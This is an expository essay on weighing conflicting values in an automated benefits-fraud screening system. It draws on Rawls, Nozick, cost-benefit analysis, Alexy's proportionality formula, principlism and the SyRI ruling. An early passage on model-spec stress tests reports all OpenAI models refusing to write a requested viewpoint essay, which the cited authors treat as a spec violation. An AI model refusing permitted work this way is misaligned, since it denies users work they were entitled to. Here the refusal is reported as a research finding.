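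In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) used forced choices to compare language models with people. They screened 23 models for consistency, used 15 in the main tasks and studied the eight most consistent in depth. They ran each prompt 50 times, shuffled the options and posed each conflict in both directions. The human answers came from the 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, with up to 607 members of the American public and 140 AI practitioners.

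When asked for the five most important of twelve values, the eight models together chose fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, the same five as the practitioners. The public's five included performance instead of fairness. In direct conflicts between values, the models generally put safety above autonomy and transparency, and privacy and fairness above performance. These preferences closely matched those of the public and the practitioners, who largely agreed with each other.

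Yamani and colleagues also asked the models to rank concrete software requirements for products such as a glucose monitor and a music service. Performance came first or second in three of the four settings, although the models had tended to rank it below privacy and fairness when the values conflicted directly. Yamani and colleagues treat this as a gap between stated and applied priorities. Some of the gap may be sensible, because a glucose monitor that gives wrong readings is useless however fair it is. Still, an auditor who relied on the abstract questions would have predicted the practical ranking badly. The inconsistency across models is probably larger than the study found, since it concentrated on the steadiest ones. The human data are also American and four years old, and newer models may answer differently.

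Forced choices can also test the written principles themselves. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict, including versions that favour one value. One request is for a board presentation promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve costs. After filtering, they had more than 410,000 scenarios and analysed a varied subset of 300,000.

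Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in over 70,000. The reasoning is that clear principles should lead models trained on them to similar answers, so disagreement may reveal a gap or contradiction in the principles. The city's auditor could test the charter similarly by giving ten caseworkers the same difficult files.

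To check this reasoning, Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's published specification. All five fell short, or their compliance was unclear, in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Some failures came from conflicting principles. One principle is to assume that users mean well, while others restrict dangerous information, so when a researcher asks a risky question, both answering and refusing can violate a principle.

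The judges are a weak point because any two agreed on only about 70% of answers, and one flagged 48% as problematic while the others flagged about 36%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these differences to ambiguous wording in the specification. The disagreements are therefore useful to whoever revises it, but they make the failure rates imprecise. Language models also wrote the scenarios, and refused to write many of the most dangerous ones, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

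Comparing models also can't reveal a mistake that they all make. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues read the specification as requiring the models to present any point of view on request, which would make the unanimous refusal a violation. An auditor who examined only the scenarios where models disagree would have missed it, so she should also check a random sample of the others.

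## Setting fixed limits and using weighted scores

After the auditor discards the dominated designs, the council still has to choose among three options. The retrained software delays 850 honest applicants, a version that reads only flagged applicants' bank records delays 450, and one that reads all applicants' records delays 750.

*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways of resolving conflicts between values. The bluntest is to let one dominant value override the others. A council in a hurry might pick whichever value is easiest to satisfy. The paper associates this approach with ethics washing, since nobody has to examine what is lost by overriding the other values.

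A second approach starts from a failure that the organisation wants to avoid. It infringes some value to make the failure less likely, then adds safeguards to limit the damage. For example, a bank might collect customers' face images to keep impostors out of their accounts, then protect the images with extra security. The safeguards may not be enough, and designers consider ethics late, after they have settled most of the system.

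A third approach comes from requirements engineering, the part of software development that works out what a system has to do. Engineers draw a diagram that links each design choice to the values it helps or harms. In an example about recognising bank customers by voice, a neural network is 5% more accurate than an older statistical model but harder to explain, and adding face data raises accuracy by 10% but reduces privacy. The engineers can see these trade-offs while the design is still easy to change, but they have to decide which to accept.

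The other two approaches are to rank the options by a weighted score and to justify overriding a value under conditions that medical ethicists developed. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that no approach suits every organisation. They recommend looking for tensions at the start, prioritising or weighting the values, and documenting the reasons. They compare the approaches by argument and do not test them on real decisions, so the paper gives little evidence of which ones work.

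### Strict priority

Philosophers have defended careful versions of letting one value win. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls puts his principles in lexical order, like words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Equal basic liberties come first, ahead of fair opportunity and the distribution of wealth. Under the priority rule quoted in Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice*, a government may restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty, not just to make everyone richer. The restriction must strengthen the liberties that everyone shares or, if it leaves some people with less liberty than others, be acceptable to the people with less.

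Rawls wanted such rules because he thought that people with no agreed way to weigh their principles can only report their own sense of the right balance and cannot argue any further. With a ranking, people also know in advance which of their interests nobody will trade away. A ranking is also easy to audit. If the council ranks privacy first, it has to choose the retrained software, and the auditor can confirm this without estimating how bad a six-week wait is.

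But suppose the city could cut the number of delayed applicants from 850 to 450 by reading a single bank account. A council that gave privacy strict priority would have to refuse, and 400 people would wait six weeks for their rent money so that one account could stay unread. Rawls's own ranking also rules out trade-offs of this kind. According to *On the Lexical Ordering of Social States* (1992), his second principle suggests that society should not accept even a tiny loss to its poorest classes in exchange for any gain, however large, to richer citizens.

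The top value can also override all the others. If the council gave strict priority to sparing honest applicants from delay, it would flag nobody, because zero delays is fewer than 450, and it would find no faulty applications. Strict priority for finding faulty applications would lead it to investigate everyone, like the second city. Lower-ranked values affect the choice only when options tie exactly on the higher ones, which seldom happens with measured quantities.

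Rawls saw this difficulty and wrote that the higher principles must set definite requirements that a society can meet in full, because otherwise the lower ones would never apply. He regarded lexical order as an approximation that holds under favourable conditions. Freedom of conscience may be such a requirement, since a state can secure it for everyone and still have decisions to make about schools and taxes. Detection is not one, because a city could always put more effort into it.

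This may be why rankings are rare in the field. Petersen looked for a detailed hierarchy of the values in AI guidelines and found none. The closest match was a European Commission statement that AI is a means to human flourishing, well-being, progress and innovation, which might put those aims above the rest. Even if it does, it would not help the council choose between privacy and accuracy, because both would be on the lower level.

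### Side constraints and minimum levels

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. A side constraint differs from a goal even when both concern the same right. Suppose the city could stop a gang from breaking into 12,000 bank accounts by searching 10,000 accounts itself. A council that aimed to minimise invasions of privacy would search them, but one that accepted a side constraint against searching people without suspicion would refuse, because the constraint applies to its own conduct.

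Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. When a city harms one resident to benefit another, no larger being both suffers the harm and enjoys the benefit, so the first resident is simply worse off. Critics find it odd to care so much about privacy and yet allow more invasions of it. A defender can reply that the city is responsible for what it does to residents in a way that it isn't for everything it fails to prevent. That reply weakens as the number of invasions the city fails to prevent grows, and Nozick left open whether constraints may be violated to avoid a catastrophe.

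Side constraints work better for deliberate acts, such as searching an account, than for errors. No investigator intends to delay an honest applicant, but every investigation risks doing so. A constraint against ever delaying an honest applicant would therefore rule out all investigations. To avoid that, the council has to specify how much risk is too much, which replaces the absolute ban with a minimum level of protection.

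A fixed limit sets a minimum for one value that gains in another cannot offset. The other values can then determine the choice among the options that meet the limit. If the council sets a limit of 500 delayed honest applicants, only the version that reads the bank records of flagged applicants qualifies. If it sets the limit at 800, the version that reads everyone's records also qualifies, and the council can weigh the two.

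In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, Sunstein (2005) accepts limits of this kind even though he defends putting prices on most risks. He imagines poor people whose polluted water gives them a one-in-20 chance of dying each year. Removing the risk would cost $5 per person, but each of them would be willing to pay only $1. Sunstein thinks it makes sense to say that the government must reduce the risk anyway, because people have a right not to face risks above a certain level. In his view, what people can claim as a right depends partly on how wealthy their society is. He thinks risks of about one in 100,000 usually don't involve rights.

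Any particular limit looks arbitrary. Under a limit of 500, the council would have to reject a version that delayed 501 people, even if it found 200 more faulty applications than any other version. No argument could show that the 501st delay makes a system unacceptable. The same is true of speed limits and voting ages, but people still have good reasons to want a line somewhere in the right region. The auditor can ask why the council chose its limit. A limit based on the number of emergency loans the council can afford to offer, for example, is less arbitrary than one that happens to be just above the current number of delays.

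A limit also treats 499 delays as no worse than none, which is a reason to keep weighing the options that meet the limit.

Several limits can be impossible to meet together. If the council allows no more than 500 delays and also forbids reading any account, none of the five options the auditor compared would pass, including having caseworkers choose the files. The council would then have to stop screening, find a new design or admit that one of its limits was negotiable. The law review article *Rights, Costs, and the Incommensurability Problem* (2000) argues that fixing the scope of a right always requires someone to weigh the costs of enforcing it against other rights and policy aims. It adds that courts often, or even usually, disguise this weighing.

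If that is right, setting a fixed limit still requires weighing values, but the weighing happens earlier. A council that sets its limits in public, before it knows which vendor will benefit from them, has less opportunity to trade away the interests of applicants who later prove inconvenient.

### Putting everything on one scale

At the opposite extreme, cost-benefit analysis puts a price on every value, so any value can offset any other. American presidents have required federal agencies to use it for major regulations since 1981. To price the lives a rule would save, agencies look at how much money people accept for taking small risks. If workers typically earn an extra $600 a year for taking a one-in-10,000 risk of death, agencies value one "statistical life" at $6 million. Sunstein stresses that this is a price for small risks, not a claim that a person would die for $6 million.

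To see what the method can offer the council, suppose it values finding a faulty application at €2,000 and avoiding an honest applicant's six-week wait at €1,000:

| Version | Value of faulty applications found | Cost of delays | Balance before privacy | Accounts read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained software | €1,200,000 | €850,000 | €350,000 | 0 |
| Bank records of those flagged | €1,140,000 | €450,000 | €690,000 | 1,450 |
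| Bank records of all applicants | €1,500,000 | €750,000 | €750,000 | 10,000 |

The council can now work out what its choice implies about the value of privacy. Reading everyone's records is the best option only if each search does less than about €7 of harm. Between €7 and about €234, the council should read only the records of flagged applicants, and above €234 it should read none. A councillor who wants to search all 10,000 accounts therefore has to argue that each search does less than about €7 of harm, which is a more specific claim than saying that privacy and fraud both matter.

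This openness is a large part of the case for a common scale. *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Sunstein, 2021) describes the method as a safeguard against guesses, appealing compromises that lack evidence, and "the wishes of the strongest people in the room". A common scale also allows comparison across cases. If the city's tax office valued the harm of searching an account at €50, the benefits office would have to explain why its figure was lower. In his 2005 essay, Sunstein cites studies in which American regulations cost anywhere from $100,000 or less to tens of millions of dollars per life saved. If those figures are right, moving money from the expensive rules to the cheap ones would save more lives.

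Critics object to the assumptions behind those studies' totals. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, whose book Sunstein reviews, argue that the studies discount future benefits as if lives were money. At the 7% annual rate that US agencies used, preventing 1,000 fatal cancers 20 years from now counts as preventing only 260 today. A single total makes a decision more transparent only if readers can also see how the analyst calculated it.

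The prices themselves are a bigger problem for the city. Agencies usually measure a benefit by how much people would pay for it, and people who apply for income support can't pay much, so their delays would count for little in the calculation. Suppose they would pay only €50 to avoid the wait. If the council used that figure instead of €1,000, the version that delays the fewest honest people could never come first, whatever price the council put on privacy.

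Adler's *Incommensurability and cost-benefit analysis* illustrates this flaw with a device that emits particles. The particles turn sunsets a red that delights rich people watching from afar, but they make it hard for the device's poor neighbours to breathe. The rich would pay more for the view than the neighbours would require as compensation, so the device passes the test even though it makes people worse off overall. Adler concludes that passing the test doesn't make a project right. He still defends the test as a procedure, because officials make mistakes about what morality requires and sometimes pursue other aims. A rule that outsiders can verify may therefore lead to better decisions than asking officials to do what is right.

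The city does not meet the conditions for that defence. *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Adler and Posner, 1999) says that agencies may need to modify or abandon the method when a project affects people with very unequal wealth or people who are poorly informed about the consequences. The council could adjust its prices for income, as *Cost–Benefit Analysis* (Hansson, 2010) suggests. Adler now prefers a different method for rules about deadly risks. According to Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), he would measure effects on well-being instead of money and give extra weight to effects on people who are worse off. Under this method, a six-week wait would count for more when the person waiting has no savings.

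Other critics doubt that better prices would help. Anderson (1993), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, argues that human life and the environment are not mere commodities, and that analysts who treat them as such overlook their role in public life. Pomona College's *Anderson's criticism of markets* outlines her broader view that people value things in different ways, only some of which suit a market. A resident might let a market research firm see her bank statements for €7 and still object if the city looked at them without asking. Unlike the firm, which made her an offer she could refuse, the city would be treating her as someone to search.

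Sunstein replies that even if money and health have no common measure, people trade one for the other when they choose jobs and products, and governments can build on those choices. He doesn't think values reduce to money either, and argued in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (Sunstein, 1994) that they are plural and that people do not assess them along a single metric. He also agrees that citizens should settle some matters by discussion, since a sensible society would not decide how much racial discrimination to permit by asking what employers would pay for it.

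The reply works best in what Sunstein calls easy cases, where people understand a risk and those who benefit from reducing it bear the whole cost. The city's case isn't one of these, because honest applicants bear the delays and searches while much of the saving goes to others. These applicants haven't made a trade-off that the council could use as a basis for its own.

Hansson offers a better answer to Anderson. He points out that the hard comparisons would remain if analysts stopped using money, because a health ministry would still have to decide how many cases of juvenile diabetes are as bad as one death. The council likewise has to choose between fewer delays and fewer searches whether or not it prices a search at €7. Comparison is therefore unavoidable, but pricing could still do harm. In Peter Huang's summary, Adler's view that incommensurability is no bar to the method has one possible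 exception, which rests on a psychological claim about treating things as commodities. An official who gets used to thinking of a search as a €7 expense may become too willing to order one.

Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that people lose welfare when their moral values are violated, and that agencies should count this loss. This is better than ignoring moral objections, but it treats a resident's objection to secret searches as a report that they upset her, when she means that they are wrong.

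Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, raises a different objection. She distinguishes the obvious question of what to do from the tragic question of whether any available option is free from serious wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis helps answer the obvious question but often hides the tragic one by suggesting that there is nothing else to answer. She thinks the tragic question is worth asking because it leads people to look for arrangements under which such choices arise less often.

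The council's table, for example, includes a cost for delays in every row, but nothing in it would lead a reader to ask why flagged applicants get no money while they wait. If the city paid them provisionally and recovered the money from those who didn't qualify, a false alarm would do much less harm. The city would lose some money to people who never repaid it, but the council would have better options to choose from.

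Nussbaum's objection is strong against a council that looks only at the total, and weaker against one that treats the total as one of several inputs, as Hansson recommends. Sunstein comes close to Hansson's view in his later essay. He imagines a rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars that would cost $1.2 billion a year and bring $740 million in measured benefits. Most of the people it saved would be small children, many of whom would otherwise have been run over by their own parents. He thinks the agency could reasonably adopt the rule despite its higher cost.

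### Three plans and a weighted score

A weighted score adds up effects as cost-benefit analysis does, but without converting them to money. The change is smaller than it seems, because Chen, in *What's in a Number*, identifies the core of cost-benefit analysis as converting effects to money and summing them, rather than using numbers as such. In the version Sanderson and colleagues describe, an organisation scores each option on several characteristics, puts the scores on a common scale, multiplies them by weights that sum to one, and adds up the results. The characteristics can be as practical as a model's complexity or as philosophical as how egalitarian it is, and Sanderson and colleagues admit that putting a precise number on egalitarianism is not easy.

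Equal weights reflect a judgment about how much each value matters, even when they are described as "non-informative". If the auditor split privacy into two criteria, one for searches and one for data storage, and weighted every criterion equally, privacy would count twice as much as before relative to each other criterion.

Suppose that the vendor offers the city three new plans, with scores from 0 to 100 for detection and for protecting honest people from wrongful investigation:

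| Plan | Detection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 20 |
| Y | 50 | 50 |
| Z | 20 | 90 |

All three plans are undominated, but no choice of weights gives Y the highest total. Y scores 50 under any weights, while X and Z both score 55 under equal weights. Shifting weight towards detection raises X's total, and shifting it towards protection raises Z's, so the better of the two always scores at least 55. Yet many people would probably find Y the most reasonable plan, because it does not do badly on either criterion.

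The cause is an assumption built into the adding, that ten points of protection are worth the same whether they raise a plan from 20 to 30 or from 80 to 90. Someone who thinks that protection matters most where it is scarce would reject this, and could rank the plans by their lower score instead, which would put Y first. (If the city ran X on a random half of the applications and Z on the rest, it would average 55 on both criteria and beat Y. But half the applicants would then get a protection of only 20, on the toss of a coin.)

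With fixed limits, a minimum of 40 on both criteria eliminates X and Z and leaves only Y. A minimum of 55 eliminates all three. If the council regards 55 as the least it can accept, it should not run the system under any of these plans. The EU expert group's rule would also require this. A weighted score cannot rule out every plan, because some plan always has the highest total, however bad the plans are.

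Weighted scores have another weakness that is harder to notice. Suppose the council gives detection a weight of 0.55 and protection 0.45. Its analyst rescales each criterion so that the lowest score among the plans becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a common way to put different measures on one scale. X then gets 1 for detection and 0 for protection, while Z gets the reverse, so X wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

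Now the vendor adds a plan W, which scores 0 for detection and 20 for protection. Nobody would choose W, since X protects people equally well and finds far more faulty applications. But the lowest detection score is now 0 instead of 20, so Z's detection score of 20 becomes 20 ÷ 90, or 0.222. The totals change as follows:

| Plan | Total without W | Total with W |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.55 | 0.55 |
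| Y | 0.429 | 0.498 |
| Z | 0.45 | **0.572** |
| W | | 0 |

Z now beats X, although neither the plans nor the council's weights have changed. Adding W stretched the detection scale from 70 points to 90, which made each point of detection worth less. Before, a point of detection added 0.55 ÷ 70, or 0.0079, to a plan's total, and a point of protection added 0.0064. With W on the list, a point of detection adds only 0.0061. The effect of a 0.55 weight depends on the scale it applies to, and until someone fixes that scale, a vendor who preferred to sell Z could get it chosen by proposing a plan that nobody wants.

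An auditor can prevent this by asking the council to fix both ends of each scale before it sees any plans. For example, a detection score of 0 could mean finding no faulty applications, and 100 finding all of them. On the original scales from 0 to 100, X scores 58.5 and Z scores 51.5, whether or not W is included. Removing dominated plans before rescaling would also have kept W from affecting the scores, but an undominated plan with an extreme score can stretch a scale too.

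The council should also publish its weights before it sees the scores, because anyone who knows the scores can choose weights that favour the system they prefer. The auditor can then test other weights. On the fixed scales, X wins if detection has a weight above 0.5, and Z wins if the weight is lower. The council's weight of 0.55 is close to 0.5, so the auditor should report that a small, reasonable change would reverse the decision. If X had still won with a weight of 0.2, she could say that the exact weights hardly mattered.

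She should also publish the separate scores next to the total, because readers who see only "58.5" can't tell that plan X scores 20 on protecting honest applicants. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, argues that some costs and benefits have no common measure, and suggests replacing one-dimensional measures as one possible response. If the council has set a minimum of 40 on both criteria, the auditor should apply it before calculating totals. Only plan Y meets that minimum, so the choice of weights will then make no difference.

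## Balancing by reasons: proportionality and principlism

A weighted score can show which plan scores highest, but a total of 58.5 is a poor answer to a resident who asks why the city's wish to read her bank account should override her privacy. Lawyers and medical ethicists have developed methods that require an institution to justify its decision step by step. Courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a government may interfere with a right. Medical ethicists use principlism, which starts from a few broad moral principles and sets conditions for overriding one of them.

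In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the German legal philosopher Alexy explains why only some norms need balancing. An official either keeps or breaks a rule such as "delete every applicant's file after two years". But officials must realise a principle such as privacy as far as the facts and competing principles allow. Most of the values in the city's charter are principles in this sense. If lawmakers have already settled a conflict with a clear rule, Alexy thinks judges should normally apply it. For example, the German constitution abolishes the death penalty, so judges should not weigh that question again.

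### Four questions

The hardest case for the council is the version of the software that reads all 10,000 applicants' bank records. It would find 750 faulty applications and delay 750 honest people, while the retrained software would find 600 and delay 850.

A court first asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim. Finding faulty applications clearly qualifies, but the auditor should still ask for a written statement of what the city wanted to achieve, dated before it approached any vendor. If the city described its aim as "checking applicants' bank records", reading the records would be the only way to achieve it, and the later questions would be pointless.

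The next question is suitability, or whether the measure helps at all. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a requirement that people pass a shooting examination to get a falconry licence, because the examination did nothing to promote proper falconry. Alexy notes that such cases are rare, because most measures help a little. The auditor would ask for a test showing that bank records improve detection on files that nobody used to build the software.

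Necessity is harder to satisfy, because a measure fails if another would work about as well and intrude less. German regulators had banned Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice, in case people mistook them for chocolate. The court held that a label would protect consumers equally well. In the city, the auditor would ask which alternatives the council tested and what the results were. Reading only flagged applicants' records would mean opening 1,450 accounts instead of 10,000, but finding only 570 faulty applications. That alternative doesn't work as well, so the auditor cannot use it to show that reading everyone's records is unnecessary.

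Suitability and necessity, much like the search for undominated options, remove harms that bring no benefit. They are not enough when a less intrusive measure harms a third value. Suppose home visits would find 750 faulty applications without opening any accounts, but would take nine weeks instead of six. They would protect privacy but make honest applicants wait longer for their rent money, so the city would have to weigh privacy against the delay.

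The fourth question is balance, which lawyers also call proportionality in the narrower sense. The more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy illustrates this with a dispute about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 German marks. The Constitutional Court considered damages a serious interference with free expression. "Born murderer" came from a running joke in which the magazine gave several people absurd birth names, so the court rated the harm to the officer as moderate at most and found damages for it disproportionate. It considered "cripple" humiliating and the harm serious, so it let the damages for that word stand.

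To weigh the intrusion of checking bank records against the benefit, the auditor would need evidence on what the statements reveal, who sees them and for how long, and what applicants say about being searched. She would also need evidence on how much detection would improve, how uncertain that estimate is, and what the city would do with the money it saved.

### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy expresses this kind of balancing as a formula. Alexy's *On Balancing and Subsumption* presents it as a counterpart to the deductive scheme that lawyers use when they apply a rule to a case. For the bank records, it looks like this:

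**weight of privacy relative to detection = (seriousness of the loss × abstract weight of privacy × reliability of the evidence) ÷ (importance of the gain × abstract weight of detection × reliability of the evidence)**

The abstract weight is how much a principle matters apart from the case at hand. For example, a court might give the right to life more abstract weight than the freedom to practise falconry. Seriousness and importance each score 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. Reliability scores 1 if the evidence is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible, and 1/4 if the claim is only not evidently false. Privacy takes precedence if the result is above 1, and detection does if it is below 1.

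Suppose privacy and detection have equal abstract weights, which cancel out. The council accepts that the loss of privacy is serious, because bank statements reveal where people shop, worship and get medical treatment. The loss is also certain, because the software will read the statements, so it scores 4 × 1 = 4. The council considers finding 150 more faulty applications a moderate gain. The evidence for this gain is only plausible, because the vendor tested the software in another city, so the gain scores 2 × 1/2 = 1. Dividing the loss by the gain gives 4, so the search is not justified.

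Better evidence or a more important gain would change the result:

| Gain in detection | Score of the gain | Weight of privacy | Verdict on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and plausible | 1 | 4 | Not justified |
| Moderate and certain | 2 | 2 | Not justified |
| Serious and plausible | 2 | 2 | Not justified |
| Serious and certain | 4 | 1 | Stalemate |

A successful local trial would therefore not be enough to justify the plan. The council would also have to argue that missing those 150 applications is serious, perhaps because the lost money would otherwise have paid for emergency housing. Even then the result would be a stalemate, and the city would be permitted but not required to search the accounts. With equal abstract weights, no gain can score more than 4, which is the score for a serious and certain loss of privacy, so the formula can permit such a loss but never require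 it.

In this form the formula compares only two principles, but the search would also spare 100 honest people a delay. If the auditor counted that as another moderate and plausible gain and added it to the first, the gains would total 2 and privacy would still take precedence by 2 to 1. She should state that adding the gains is her own assumption.

### Six conditions for overriding a principle

The best-known version of principlism comes from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Their four principles are respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. They make the principles more specific where they can and balance them where conflict remains. Sanderson and colleagues summarise six conditions that any such balancing must meet. Here they are applied to the search of all 10,000 accounts:

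| Condition | Does the search meet it? |
|---|---|
| The reasons for the favoured value are stronger than those for the overridden one | No, if the gain is moderate and uncertain and the loss is serious and certain |
| Overriding the value has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose | Probably, if the vendor's results hold up on local files |
| No alternative is morally preferable | Doubtful, since reading only flagged applicants' records opens 8,550 fewer accounts |
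| The infringement is the smallest that would achieve the purpose | No, if the software reads every transaction when monthly income would be enough |
| The institution minimises the harmful effects | Not until the city deletes the data promptly and finds a way to support people while they wait |
| The institution treats everyone affected impartially | Doubtful, if the city searches people who claim income support but not firms that claim business grants |

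Under both methods, the city should not search everyone's accounts on the present evidence. Both also require the council to show that the measure works, that it has looked for something less harmful, and that its reasons are strong enough.

Proportionality and principlism treat alternatives differently. Under the necessity test, an alternative counts only if it works about as well. Under principlism it has to be morally preferable, so the council might have to accept finding 180 fewer faulty applications to leave 8,550 accounts unopened. A court could reach the same conclusion, but only at the balancing stage. The six conditions also make mitigation and impartiality separate requirements, which an auditor using the proportionality test could easily overlook. But they include no separate check of whether the aim is legitimate.

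Neither method can establish that reading a bank statement is a serious intrusion. The first of the six conditions also leaves open what makes one justification stronger than another. Sanderson and colleagues point out that some developers may try to maximise total benefit while others give priority to the worst off. Under the prices used earlier, a council that wanted the highest total benefit and put the harm of a search at €5 would read everyone's records. One that gave priority to honest applicants with no savings might prefer to search only flagged applicants, because that delays the fewest honest people.

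Doctors who use principlism can also rely on medicine's common goals, its long professional history with clear duties, and its ways of holding practitioners to account, as Sanderson and colleagues mention. Software developers mostly lack these. A hospital ethics committee has many earlier cases to compare with a new one, whereas the council may be the first in its region to consider a search like this. Publishing its reasons would help later councils.

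### How courts have balanced

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) is a real case similar to the city's. SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked data from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies to identify people worth investigating for fraud. Civil society groups and a trade union federation argued that the law authorizing it violated the right to respect for private life.

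The court sided with the government on the early points. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that uncontested estimates, including €153 million of social security fraud, showed a pressing need. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced nothing useful, but the court held that the state did not have to prove the system's effectiveness in advance. It also rejected their claim that stricter checks on new applications would make SyRI unnecessary, because they had too little evidence for it.

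The law failed the balancing test. It allowed officials to use 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that the law excluded. The state kept the risk model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it. In court, the state said that the model gave points for various indicators and flagged people who scored above a threshold, but it did not reveal the indicators or show how they had been validated. The state did not automatically tell people that the model had flagged them, although a risk report could stay on file for two years.

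The court found that this secrecy made it impossible to verify whether SyRI's safeguards against discrimination were adequate, though it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make biased connections with low income or an immigrant background. Staff did check for false positives, but the court considered this insufficient because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

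The court also wanted an independent body to review each project as a whole before it began. Under the law, each participating agency judged only whether its own data were necessary. A national steering group gave non-binding advice, and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The state had assessed the law's effects on privacy before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied, and could not adequately explain why it had not assessed each project separately.

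The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the successful claimants and the people whose interests they represented. It left in place agencies' more general power to share data, did not order the state to publish the risk model, and did not rule out risk profiles in principle. The judgment's treatment of missing evidence is the most useful part for an auditor. If the city refuses to show how its software works, the auditor shouldn't assume that the hidden part is satisfactory, but she can report that the city has failed to show that the intrusion is proportionate.

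Secrecy was also central to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the credit agency sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It refused to explain further, citing trade secrets.

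The Court held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because she could not understand them well enough to contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data about her would have changed the result. The city's letter about a mismatched rent figure would give this kind of explanation if it added that the software would not have flagged the application had the figures matched.

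A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected that rule because a country cannot fix the outcome in advance when EU law requires the authority or court to balance the interests in each case. The ruling makes it harder for the city's vendor to refuse the auditor outright, since a judge would look for a way to protect the secret while still giving the applicant some explanation.

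The ruling concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The city's software probably makes such decisions, because a flag holds up a payment before anyone looks at the file. If a caseworker properly reviewed each flag before holding up the payment, the city might not have to give this particular explanation, though the charter would still require one.

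Neither court put numbers on the interests it weighed. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's theory is only a partly accurate description of the German court's decisions, and fits badly where the court strikes down a statute. If so, an objection to his formula may not apply to the way judges balance.

### Objections to balancing

The legal philosopher Stavros Tsakyrakis objects that proportionality presents itself as neutral and separate from moral reasoning. A judge who says that privacy "outweighs" detection may only be stating an intuition, and the weighing metaphor makes it sound like a measurement. Multiplying 4 by 1/2 could make this worse by giving the intuition a number.

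Alexy replies that each number stands for a claim that somebody has to defend. In the *Titanic* case, the 4 for "cripple" stood for the claim that the word humiliated a disabled man in public, which is a moral argument. He cites a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court took ten pages to justify how serious it judged an intrusion to be. His reply works for a court that writes out its reasons, but a council could enter "4" in a spreadsheet without giving any. The auditor should therefore treat a score without an argument as missing evidence.

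A related worry is that balancing makes every right negotiable. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that balancing is irrational and deprives rights of their force, and Alexy responds in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*. Part of his answer is that the scores on his scale double at each step, so a right becomes harder to override as the intrusion becomes more serious. Alexy also allows that a principle could have infinite abstract weight, which would make it an absolute constraint. But he rejects replacing balancing with a guaranteed minimum, because a government could then impose a serious loss for a trivial reason as long as it left the minimum intact.

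Timothy Endicott raises the problem of incommensurability. If privacy and detection have no common measure, it's unclear what a judge is doing when she decides that one outweighs the other. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared a similar exercise to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

Alexy replies that judges compare the two values from the single point of view of the constitution, and that apparent incommensurability is then only disagreement. This seems too quick. A constitution that protects two values does not necessarily specify how much of one is worth how much of the other, and neither does the city's charter. Chapman (2013), in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility*, argues more modestly that we can compare how far a decision satisfies each value without measuring the values in the same units. Searching every account would give up most of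 what the council means by privacy, while raising detection from 60% to 75% of faulty applications. Someone can reasonably find this a bad exchange without putting a number on the worth of either. The comparison is less helpful when the losses and gains are of similar size, and Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, considers whether the options might then be on a par.

*How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* argues that criticism of balancing matters in practice only if critics can offer convincing alternatives, such as a reduced form of proportionality without the final weighing. That alternative would be worse for the city. The search of all 10,000 accounts has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, and has no equally effective substitute among the versions the council has compared, so the auditor would have to approve it if she stopped after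 these three questions.

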